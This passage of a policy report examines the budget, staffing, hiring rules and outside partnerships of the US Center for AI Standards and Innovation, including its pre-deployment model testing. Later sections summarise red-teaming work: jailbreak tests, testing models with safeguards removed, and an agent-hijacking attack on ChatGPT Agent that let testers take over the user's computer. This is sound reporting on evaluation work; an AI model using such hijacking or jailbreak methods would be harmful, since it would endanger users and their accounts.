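| Total | $52.0 million | about 149 |

Almost half of the money would go to developing evaluations and standards. Running tests costs less, but IFP stressed that it involves more than starting a program and reading a score. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to try many combinations to find its best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty.

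IFP estimated the cost per employee at about $350,000. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. It based the multiplier on NIST's accounts, in which internal operating costs in FY2025 were 1.78 times salaries.

IFP then added three mark-ups. It increased the staff bill by 10 percent for other overhead, and added 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent of it for computing. For one employee, the sum goes as follows:

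- $350,000 for salary and related costs
- $35,000 for other overhead, making $385,000
- $38,500 for contracts and grants
- $30,800 for computing
- $454,300 in total

The same calculation in one step is $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18.

IFP estimated that an "equipped" center, able to carry out all its tasks, would cost up to $84 million a year, while a "limited" center would cost $26 million. The limited center would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards and do some research on foreign AI, but it would drop many of the secondary tasks.

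The $26 million is close to the administration's request for FY2027. The similarity is only weak support for either number, because IFP knew about the request when it published its estimate. IFP thought the request was too low because officials had prepared it before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

IFP also calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its center the same share of government spending as Britain gives the UK institute. This number is hard to reproduce. The UK institute's £66 million a year is about 0.005 percent of British public spending, which is about £1.3 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, would be about $350 million. Getting $850 million requires a British total of around £540 billion, which is nearer to the day-to-day budgets of government departments than to all public spending. Either figure measures national effort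 rather than need, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### How many people each budget supports

Every cost in IFP's calculation rises in proportion to staff, so the same figures can be used to work out how many people a given budget would support. Dividing $10 million by 1.1 and then by 1.18 leaves $7.7 million for staff, enough for 22 people at $350,000 each.

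| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Left for staff | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's ceiling for FY2026 | $7.7 million | 22 |
| $15 million | The ceiling plus half of the modernization fund loan | $11.6 million | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | $15.4 million | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center | $20.0 million | 57 |
| $28.0 million | President's request for FY2027 | $21.6 million | 62 |
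| $84 million | IFP's equipped center | $64.7 million | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $77.0 million | 220 |

These are estimates of how many people the money could support, not how many the center has or could recruit. They also assume the center spends all of the money on its own work. The House committee's $15 million for FY2027 would support fewer than 33 people because it also has to cover the chip security grants.

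IFP's $84 million figure roughly agrees with the rest of its method. The four workstreams account for about 149 people. IFP added one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, or another 15 to 25 people. With the mark-ups, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. To reach $84 million, the center would need about 36 leaders and support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams. IFP described $84 million as an upper figure, and the difference of $5 million to $10 million is small compared with the gap between $84 million and $10 million.

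IFP's prices fit the UK institute's figures less well. At those prices, the institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26 would support about 195 people. The institute reports "100+" technical staff, a minimum that leaves out its other teams, so its true total may not be far from 195. But if it has only a little over 100 technical staff, it spends more than $800,000 for each of them, including support staff, grants and all other costs. At that rate, a US office with $10 million would have about a dozen technical staff.

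Raising the budget from $10 million to $84 million would take another $74 million a year, and IFP suggested several sources besides a larger appropriation. NIST could move money within its research account, but $74 million is about 9 percent of what Congress provided for NIST's own research in FY2026, and it would have to come from laboratories that the administration already wants to cut. The Commerce Department also has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but like the modernization loan, it suits equipment better than salaries. Other agencies could pay the center to run evaluations for them. IFP thought such smaller stopgaps would not be enough even for the limited center.

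### Weak points in the estimate

IFP was arguing for a larger center, and the evaluation organizations it consulted would probably like their field to grow. The estimate is still worth considering, because IFP published its assumptions and others can change them. Several of the assumptions are open to some doubt.

IFP used the same salary for everyone, and acknowledged that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. These errors may largely cancel out in an office of 185 people, but an office of 22 may consist mostly of senior specialists, in which case the true headcount would be lower.

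The further 10 percent for overhead may count some expenses twice, since NIST's internal operating costs presumably already include administration and equipment. Without that 10 percent, the equipped center would cost about $76 million.

The computing budget looks too low. Eight percent comes to about $31,000 per employee, or less than $700,000 a year for a center with $10 million. According to IFP, testers have to run a model many times in different arrangements to find its limits, and each run costs money. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is due to get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will use AI far more heavily than a testing office would, but its budget shows how large the cost of running models can become. If the center needed 30 percent for computing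 instead of 8, the equipped version would cost about $100 million, and $10 million would support 18 or 19 people.

IFP also expected the center to build most of its tests early, because a test could run "for many years before needing major updates". This seems optimistic, since models have repeatedly reached near-perfect scores on tests that were difficult a year or two earlier, and a test that every new model passes is no longer useful for comparing them. So the engineers IFP wanted to move to other work might have to keep building tests.

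IFP called detecting hidden backdoors in AI models an open research problem and said the center could employ many more people on it before the benefits diminished. IFP kept its estimate low because outsiders can do much of this research. It also assigned few people to measuring general capabilities, which companies already do well. It assumed that agencies such as the Department of Energy would help build tests for weapons risks. Without that help, the center would need more staff.

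The larger disagreement is about which tasks the center should take on. IFP's larger version of the center costs $58 million more than its smaller one, and most of the difference pays for tasks that a critic could give to someone else or drop, such as running hackathons or helping to set up a network through which banks and utilities would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. A center that only developed standards and evaluations, monitored AI and ran tests would need just the two middle workstreams, which would cost about $50 million a year with IFP's mark-ups but before any support staff.

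## Staff numbers, pay and people on loan

Using IFP's figures for cost per person, the center's $10 million a year would support about 22 people. NIST does not appear to have published staff numbers for the institute or the center. The only public evidence of their size is lists of leaders, comparisons with Britain and journalists' descriptions.

### An unpublished headcount

The evidence on staffing in 2024 is mostly about the institute's leaders. In February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, as chief technology officer. In April, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed five more people. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, Adam Russell became chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell became chief of staff and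 acting chief operating officer. Mark Latonero was to lead international engagement, and Rob Reich joined as an adviser. The institute had seven named leaders about five weeks after Congress first allowed it funding, but it is unclear how many people worked under them.

That July, Kelly said the institute was also recruiting "top researchers from MIT, Stanford" to work alongside NIST's own scientists. She was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in the interview *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, said the UK institute already had dozens of technical staff.

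The best estimate for 2026 is a ratio. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in a publication on AI policy, put the UK institute's staff at "more than three times" the center's, without giving a headcount for either. There are two ways to turn this into a rough number:

- If Transformer compared technical staff only, the "100+" reported by Britain's AI Security Institute would put the center at around 33.
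- If Transformer compared all staff, and the UK institute had the 195 or so people that its budget would support at IFP's prices, the center had fewer than 65.

The center probably had a few dozen people, but any more exact number would be a guess. The British "100+" is a minimum, so the center's true figure could be higher, and "more than three times" means it could also be lower. In November 2026 ABC News reported that the center had lost staff, so the number may have fallen since Transformer's estimate.

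Any count also depends on who is considered part of the center. NIST (2026) divides its AI work between the center and its much older Information Technology Laboratory. A scientist from that laboratory who helps with a test might or might not count, and the same is true of anyone on loan. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 staff in March 2026, according to a question from Senator Cantwell in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026). A center of 33 people would be about 1 percent of that.

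### Six teams in two cities

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and describes them as small.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacking AI agents to find weaknesses, and writing guidelines for secure development |
| Applied Systems | Measuring how AI performs in real workplaces, and checking whether tests measure what they should |
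| Chem/Bio | Testing what models can do in chemistry and biology, including designing molecules |
| Cyber | Testing whether models can find software flaws and exploit them |
| Frontier Assessment | Assessing American and foreign models, working with developers on pre-deployment tests, and briefing the government |
| Partnerships | Managing agreements with developers and universities, and helping to write voluntary standards |

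If the center had 33 people, including a few leaders and support staff, each team would have about five. A team would then lose a fifth of its staff if one person resigned, and the other teams could not easily fill the gap, because a specialist in software flaws cannot judge whether a model's advice on handling a virus would work.

The work also seems unevenly divided. The Frontier Assessment team covers general capabilities, Chinese models, pre-deployment tests, reports for officials and the computing tools for running large evaluations quickly. If an American developer and a Chinese one released important models in the same week, much of the extra work would fall on that team.

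The center has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so the office there makes it easier to meet developers and recruit researchers who do not want to move across the country. NIST requires staff to work in person, though it allows other arrangements for "some forms of engagement", probably meaning work by people who are not employees.

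Employees must be US citizens. This is normal for federal jobs, and much of the center's work concerns national security, but it rules out many good candidates. American universities and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, and even permanent residents with long experience of frontier models are ineligible to work at the center.

The page also says that each of the six teams "is not hiring at this time". Nine months earlier, NIST had invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and security experts to register their interest, and promised to engage "a wide range of AI experts" over the following months. The center may since have filled its vacancies or run short of money for new posts. The update came on the last day of FY2026, when the next year's budget was unsettled.

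### How the center hires

An ordinary federal appointment takes about 100 days on average and goes through these steps:

1. A manager describes the job, and personnel staff assign it a pay level.
2. The agency advertises it on the government's jobs website.
3. Personnel staff score the applicants, give preference to military veterans and send the manager a shortlist.
4. The manager interviews people from the shortlist and makes a provisional offer.
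5. Investigators check the candidate's background. Work with classified material also requires a security clearance, which can add months.

The third step is awkward for an AI office, because the people scoring the applications may not be able to tell an excellent machine learning researcher from an average one. "Direct hire" authority lets an agency skip the scoring and the veterans' preference when candidates are scarce. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, allowed direct hiring for several kinds of AI job across the government. Agencies can also fill posts in the "excepted service", which is outside the normal competition and gives them more freedom to design their own selection process. Both routes shorten the search, but candidates still need a background check.

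These rules did not help much when NIST could not fill posts. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, testified in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring after Congress cut its FY2024 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics report *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). The freeze must have had exceptions, since Kelly was talking about new recruits two months later. President Trump then froze civilian hiring across most of the government from January to October 2025. The office was therefore trying to grow during a hiring freeze in two of its first three calendar years.

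The institute had to compete for AI specialists with every department that wanted to use AI, and most of those departments had larger budgets. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described the Biden administration's campaign to bring such specialists into government. The White House had counted 250 hires by October 2024, and a federal task force planned to recruit more than 500 data scientists, software engineers and other specialists in the year to September 2025.

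Obernolte's 2026 bill would establish the center in law but limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. In other federal laws, terms like this usually refer to a small group of posts that an agency can fill outside the ordinary hiring rules, often at higher pay. Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear. The cap would matter more if the budget grew. With the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted, the center could afford about 220 people, but a low cap might keep it from hiring the specialists it had money for.

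### The ceiling on pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps each and adjusts pay by location. In Washington, the highest step, GS-15 step 10, paid $195,200 in 2025. That was also the legal maximum for the whole scale, so a senior researcher in San Francisco, a more expensive city, could earn no more. NIST has its own system, which groups the 15 grades into a few broad bands. The bands give managers more freedom in setting starting salaries, but the top band has the same maximum.

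IFP thought the center would have to pay its scientists and engineers at least GS-15 rates, and its team leaders and senior researchers more than the ordinary pay ceiling. It identified two legal ways to exceed the ceiling. NIST can use the excepted service, or it can create "scientific or professional" and "senior level" posts, which are for experts who do not run large organizations. In 2025, these posts paid up to $225,700 at agencies with a certified appraisal system, which is $30,500, or about 16 percent, above the ordinary ceiling.

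In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, at least 50% more than the federal ceiling. Staff also receive shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Employees who leave for the government can lose shares that have not yet vested, and keeping the rest can limit the work they do there. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a former OpenAI engineer who kept OpenAI shares could not test OpenAI's models without a waiver. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly.

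Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit anyone to government and even harder to find testing experts, who could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the center needed money to attract talented people for "tours of duty". An appropriation alone would pay for more posts but would not change their maximum salaries.

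Even so, the institute recruited some very strong people. Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and had led alignment work at OpenAI. He was still head of AI safety more than two years after his appointment. Transformer reported that the center was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. In the CSIS interview, Kelly attributed such recruitment to the number of "patriots" in the field. But low pay limits the center to people who care enough about the work, or have enough savings, to take a large pay cut, and it becomes a greater obstacle as the center tries to hire dozens of them.

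### Ways to borrow people

A federal office that cannot hire fast enough can borrow employees from other agencies. These employees, called detailees, work for the office for a limited time but stay on their home agency's payroll. The borrowing agency normally reimburses the home agency for their salaries. The home agency can waive repayment only in limited circumstances, chiefly when the work also serves its own mission. For example, the Department of Energy could probably justify lending the center a nuclear weapons specialist without repayment to help test models for nuclear risks, since preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is part of the department's job.

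The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits. Borrowed staff keep their old jobs and usually their old salaries, and the two employers negotiate who pays. A professor who earns more than the federal pay ceiling can therefore work at an agency without taking a pay cut. Companies are not eligible, so OpenAI could not lend the center an engineer this way.

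Guest researchers work at NIST under an agreement but are not federal employees. Their home institution or another sponsor usually pays them. Company staff can be guest researchers.

Fellowships vary more in who pays the fellow. NIST lists one at the center, the National Research Council's associateship program, for which the Applied Systems team accepts applicants in February and August. At NIST these associates are mostly recent PhDs on two-year federal appointments, so they are temporary staff rather than people on loan. Some other Washington fellowships are closer to loans, because a charity pays the fellow to work in a government office.

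| Arrangement | Who pays | How long | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail with reimbursement | The borrowing agency repays the lender | By agreement, often up to a year | Either agency |
| Detail without reimbursement | The lending agency | By agreement, often up to a year | Either agency |
| IPA assignment | Either employer, or both | Up to two years, plus an extension of up to two more | Either employer |
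| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution or a sponsor | By agreement | NIST or the home institution |
| National Research Council associate | NIST | Two years | NIST; there is no home employer |

Guest researchers do not have to be citizens, and NIST has long relied on scientists from abroad. In early 2026 there were reports that NIST planned to limit their stays to three years. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) told NIST to stop until Congress could consider whether the change was necessary, and complained that NIST had left its own scientists and visiting researchers "in the dark". In a question to Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, Cantwell put the number affected at up to 500. In written answers collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, Raman neither endorsed nor rejected the limit, and promised access to the best talent and safeguards for research security.

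The change probably had little direct effect on the center. The reports concerned NIST's campuses in Maryland and Colorado, and the center's most sensitive work would be closed to most foreign visitors anyway. The three-year limit is also long for AI research. But guest research was one of the few ways around the citizenship rule, and a foreign scientist who heard that NIST was barring people from laboratories might not apply.

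### How much the office borrowed, and lent

No public count exists of people on loan to the institute or the center, so outsiders can't tell what share of the staff they made up. Several of the institute's early leaders had backgrounds that suggest temporary arrangements. Reich is a Stanford professor, and Russell came from a research institute at the University of Southern California. Both appointments could have been IPA assignments, but a professor on leave with a short federal appointment would look much the same from outside.

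The recruitment notices are better evidence that the center planned to use outsiders. In December 2025 NIST offered three ways to get involved: federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. The center also works with officials from other agencies who are not on loan. According to NIST, its taskforce on testing AI for national security had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Members keep their existing jobs and bosses, and attend on behalf of their own agencies.

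In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center.

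How much the center would lose depends on the terms of the arrangement, which Reuters did not give. If the center kept paying the three officials, it would spend about $1 million a year on them, or a tenth of its appropriation, based on IFP's average cost per employee. It might lose very little if they kept doing its work from another building. ABC News said in November that the center's officials had been asked to report to a White House office "informally". An informal arrangement may lack the written agreement and end date that a formal detail normally has, which would make it harder for the center to plan its staffing.

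### Whether loans are a good substitute

Borrowing staff can be faster than hiring them. Two agencies can agree on a detail without advertising a job, and an official from the Pentagon or an intelligence agency may already have the security clearance that a new recruit would wait months for. Loans also give a small office access to skills it needs only occasionally. For example, the center might need an expert on a particular class of toxins for six weeks a year, which would not justify a permanent job.

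Kratsios's phrase "tours of duty" also implies that turnover is useful in itself. Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, and a researcher who left a company three years ago may no longer know how it trains its models. For decades, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has brought in program managers for a few years at a time. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because DARPA's managers mostly choose and supervise projects that other organizations carry out. The center's staff build and run tests themselves, and their successors have to be able to use and repair those tests.

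Much of a tester's knowledge is hard to write down, such as which questions in a benchmark are faulty, which settings bring out a model's full ability, and whom to call at a developer when access stops working. A team of five that loses two borrowed members at the end of a year may have to relearn much of this. Permanent employees leave too, but their jobs have no fixed end date.

Agencies can recall staff they have lent, which is a greater risk for the center than for most offices. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026, many agencies suddenly needed people who understood AI and hacking. A security agency that had lent such a person to the center would have had a strong reason to take them back when the center needed them most.

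Critics also worry about divided loyalties. A detailee's next promotion may depend on managers at the home agency. A professor on an IPA assignment may return to a laboratory that accepts money from an AI company, and a fellow's salary may come from a charity with firm views on AI policy. Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. They apply to detailees and IPA assignees, and generally treat a home employer's finances as the official's own. Guest researchers are not federal employees, so NIST has to rely more on the terms of its agreements with them.

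But permanent staff can also have divided loyalties. A tester on a federal salary who hopes to work at Anthropic or OpenAI in two years has a reason not to annoy either company, and the pay gap makes that move very attractive. Conflict-of-interest rules apply once an official starts negotiating for a job, but they do little about one who only hopes for a job. The objection to staff on loan is therefore strongest when the lender has a direct stake in a test result, and much weaker for, say, a biologist on loan from a government health agency.

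When an agency lends the center an employee on an unreimbursed detail, the agency keeps paying the salary and loses the person's work. IFP counted details and IPA assignments among the "piecemeal solutions" that could not staff even its limited version of the center. A team of about five can take on only a few borrowed specialists at a time, because its permanent members have to train them, check their work and keep the tests running after they leave.

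## Reliance on consortium members, other agencies and AI companies

With a few dozen staff and about $10 million a year, the institute could not do all the work that two presidents assigned it. It relied on a consortium of outside organizations, other governments and agencies, and the companies whose models it tested. With a larger budget, NIST could have paid for substitutes for some of this help, but it could not have bought other parts, such as access to an unreleased model.

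### The consortium

To join the consortium, an organization sent NIST a letter describing what it could offer. If NIST accepted, the organization would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2023). Under this standard contract, a federal laboratory and an outside partner can share staff, equipment, data and inventions. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the law does not let the laboratory pay the partner.

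Members got no federal money through the consortium. The membership terms in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) call for "expertise, products, data, and/or models" and list no fee, so joining probably takes mainly staff time. NIST has not published how much time members gave. If 290 members each lent a tenth of one person's time, for example, they would supply the work of 29 full-time people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, that work would be worth about $10 million a year, as much as Congress allowed the center.

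The real value to the institute was probably much lower, because members decided whom to send and what to work on, and NIST staff had to organize hundreds of representatives with different interests.

The consortium started in February 2024 with about 200 members and had more than 290 by 7 December, when they first met in person, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members had worked on managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, model security and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They presented a template for organizations to report how they manage AI risks, lessons on testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of safeguards for models that companies offer as online services.

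This work was useful for writing guidance, but none of it tested a particular model. The consortium was badly placed to run such tests because its members competed with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged (ANSI, 2024), and neither would want the other to examine its next model. Under the current agreement, the only public description of the consortium that members may give includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

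Outsiders cannot easily judge how much work the consortium saved the institute. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST finished five guidelines and tools that Biden's executive order required. In a set of slides, it credited them to the institute and to NIST's AI Innovation Lab, so the consortium's contribution is unclear.

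In December 2024 the consortium was closed to new members, and NIST expected to reopen it the following year. NIST did not reopen it until 29 May 2026, when it also renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST then expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, 20 months after the Maryland meeting. The phrase suggests that the consortium had done little in the meantime, although this was when the center received its seventeen taskings and most needed help.

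The new consortium has wider aims, including the promotion of American AI. NIST set up six groups:

- drafting standards for testing AI systems
- building tools to assess risks and impacts
- finding gaps in evaluation methods
- studying the flaws of generative AI, together with the intelligence agencies' research arm
- designing templates for documenting models and data
- sharing methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks, a group that NIST restarted from the old consortium

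The consortium's groups on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological risks are the closest to the center's own testing. Much of the other groups' work would help NIST's other AI programs at least as much as it would help the center.

Running the consortium, which has more than 280 members, also creates a lot of paperwork for an agency that was short of staff. Every existing member had to sign an amended agreement, which must name everyone who takes part, even informally. To add someone, a member needs a further amendment, and the new person has to wait until NIST returns the signed copy.

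Members may not publicly add to the approved description, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. Some control is justified because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But the rules also prevent members from telling outsiders about work that NIST has not published.

### The planned award to RAND

A CRADA could not pay for outside research, so NIST needed a different arrangement to do that, and it was already considering one when the institute began. On 2 November 2023, NIST staff told House Science Committee aides that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, according to Heather Vaughan in the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Vaughan was a spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the committee. She said that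 NIST had planned no apparent competition for the grants and had published no notice of the funding. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's leading Democrat, organized the 14 December letter in which six members questioned NIST's plans. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members wanted details of how NIST would fund and oversee the work. Besides their doubts about scientific review, they objected to the lack of a competition and complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy".

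The letter did not name the groups. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, identified one of them as RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that the committee meant RAND, and the other group remained unnamed.

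RAND's critics also feared that NIST would end up measuring unlikely disasters instead of harms that AI was already causing. Earlier in 2023, RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, and RAND's senior staff had contributed heavily to Biden's executive order. People could reasonably disagree about these research priorities. The complaint about the lack of competition is stronger because it would apply to any recipient, and open applications would also have let the institute compare RAND with other candidates.

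NIST replied publicly that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". Its spokesperson would not say whether staff had told the committee about RAND. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models, but according to an article on AIPressRoom it was unclear whether this was a response to the letter. NIST does not appear to have made an award to RAND under the plan. The committee's account supports the claim that NIST discussed grants without a competition, but the evidence does not show that NIST ever chose RAND or paid it anything.

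### Britain and other American agencies

The UK institute had a team that already tested unreleased models, which the consortium could not offer. In June 2024 Anthropic let the UK institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reported that it shared the results with the American institute. This was two months before the American institute had its own agreement with Anthropic.

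That autumn the two institutes jointly evaluated the upgraded version of the model, running separate tests and publishing the findings together in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, of which 32 were private |
| Software and AI development | A public set of tasks on improving AI models | Private tests of software engineering, reasoning and agent tasks |
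| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |
| Biology | Research questions, with and without specialist software | Not published |

Private tests take experts a long time to write, but they are worth the effort because a model may have seen a public test and its answers in its training data. Without the British hacking tests, the upgraded model would have looked no better at hacking than its rivals. It solved 32.5 percent of the American institute's 40 challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent, a difference of one challenge. On the British "apprentice" level tasks, the upgraded model solved 36 percent and the best comparison model 29 percent.

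The partnership survived the change of government and the American institute's first renaming. In July 2026 the two offices tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after the model's release. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

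The center can use British tests of an American model only if the developer gives Britain access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) described reports that neither company would let the UK institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The companies decided model by model, so the center could lose British help on a particular model with little warning.

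Tests for weapons risks require secret knowledge, which American agencies supply. Even the list of test questions may be secret if it reveals which steps the government thinks are hardest. The institute therefore could not have ended its reliance on these agencies by hiring more machine learning engineers.

In October 2024 President Biden directed the institute, in a national security memorandum on AI, to coordinate classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with other agencies, and to test at least two frontier models before their release. The next month the institute formed the taskforce on testing AI for national security, known as TRAINS. NIST listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to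 PNNL (2024), one of the ten. MeriTalk reported that the members would each contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, and would work together to attack models and assess national security risks.

The center saves money by relying on these agencies for classified work, but it has little control over them. It can call a meeting of the taskforce but cannot order the Department of Energy to test a model by a given date. If an agency finds a serious problem in a classified test, it may be unable to explain the problem to center staff who lack security clearances, and the public may not find out about it.

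The center can buy some unclassified expertise. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025), a Texas contractor, announced that the center had selected it to help develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. The center can order up to $3 million of work under the arrangement, equal to 30 percent of a year's appropriation, though it may spread the orders over several years or order less.

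Cooperation can also add to the center's workload. NIST lists an agreement for the center to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to AI models. Unless the GSA pays for this work, the center has to find the staff time.

### What AI companies supply

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Under the memoranda described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models before and after their public release and do research with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

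On 5 May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements also let evaluators from other agencies take part and allow testing in classified environments, which weapons specialists need because they cannot type secret questions into a company's ordinary chatbot.

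Developers often provide the center with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards. A public model may refuse to write code for a cyberattack, so testers can't tell whether it is capable of doing so. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model if they jailbroke or stole it.

| What the developer supplies | Could the government get it another way? |
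|---|---|
| Use of a released model | Yes, at the public price and under the company's rules |
| Access before release | No |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Not for closed models. Testers can alter an open model themselves |
| Information about how the safeguards work | Only partly, by experimenting from outside |
| Engineering help | Partly. The center could hire engineers, but they could not change the company's systems |

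OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed account of this help. OpenAI gave the center early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer to carry out tasks, so the testers could learn how it was built. They later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

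The UK institute got deeper access in a separate project on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the automatic bans that so many dangerous requests would normally have triggered. The testers met OpenAI staff roughly once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

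The two projects had different aims, so the contrast does not prove that the center got less because it was smaller. But developers' help is only a partial substitute for staff, because the kind of access the British had takes up a lot of the testers' time as well as the developer's. A team of about five could hardly hold weekly meetings, look for new attacks and recheck every repair for several companies at once.

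The center can do more without a developer's permission when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then download the model, run it and try to remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 was tested a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights, and the testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. For the closed American models in the comparison, they had versions with the safeguards switched off.

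Developers' cooperation remained voluntary under the testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed what the tests would measure or when companies would start using them.

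### Whether dependence makes the center lenient

Critics can build a conflict-of-interest argument from these arrangements:

1. The center cannot test an unreleased closed model unless the developer provides it.
2. The developer can refuse at any time, with no legal penalty.
3. Without such models, the center would lose much of its purpose.
4. The center therefore has a reason to avoid annoying developers, and may test or report on their models too mildly.

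The center needs AI companies to give it access to their models, except those that anyone can download. It can therefore publish a harsh report on a Chinese open model without worrying about losing access. If its reports on Chinese models are more critical than those on American ones, readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the center's need for access.

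Developers can refuse government testing, as the British experience shows. But refusing may hurt them, because the government buys AI and could regulate it, and a company that turns away federal testers gives Congress a reason to make testing compulsory. Companies also benefit from the tests. OpenAI learned of a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent before criminals were known to have used it, and it can tell customers that government experts have examined its products.

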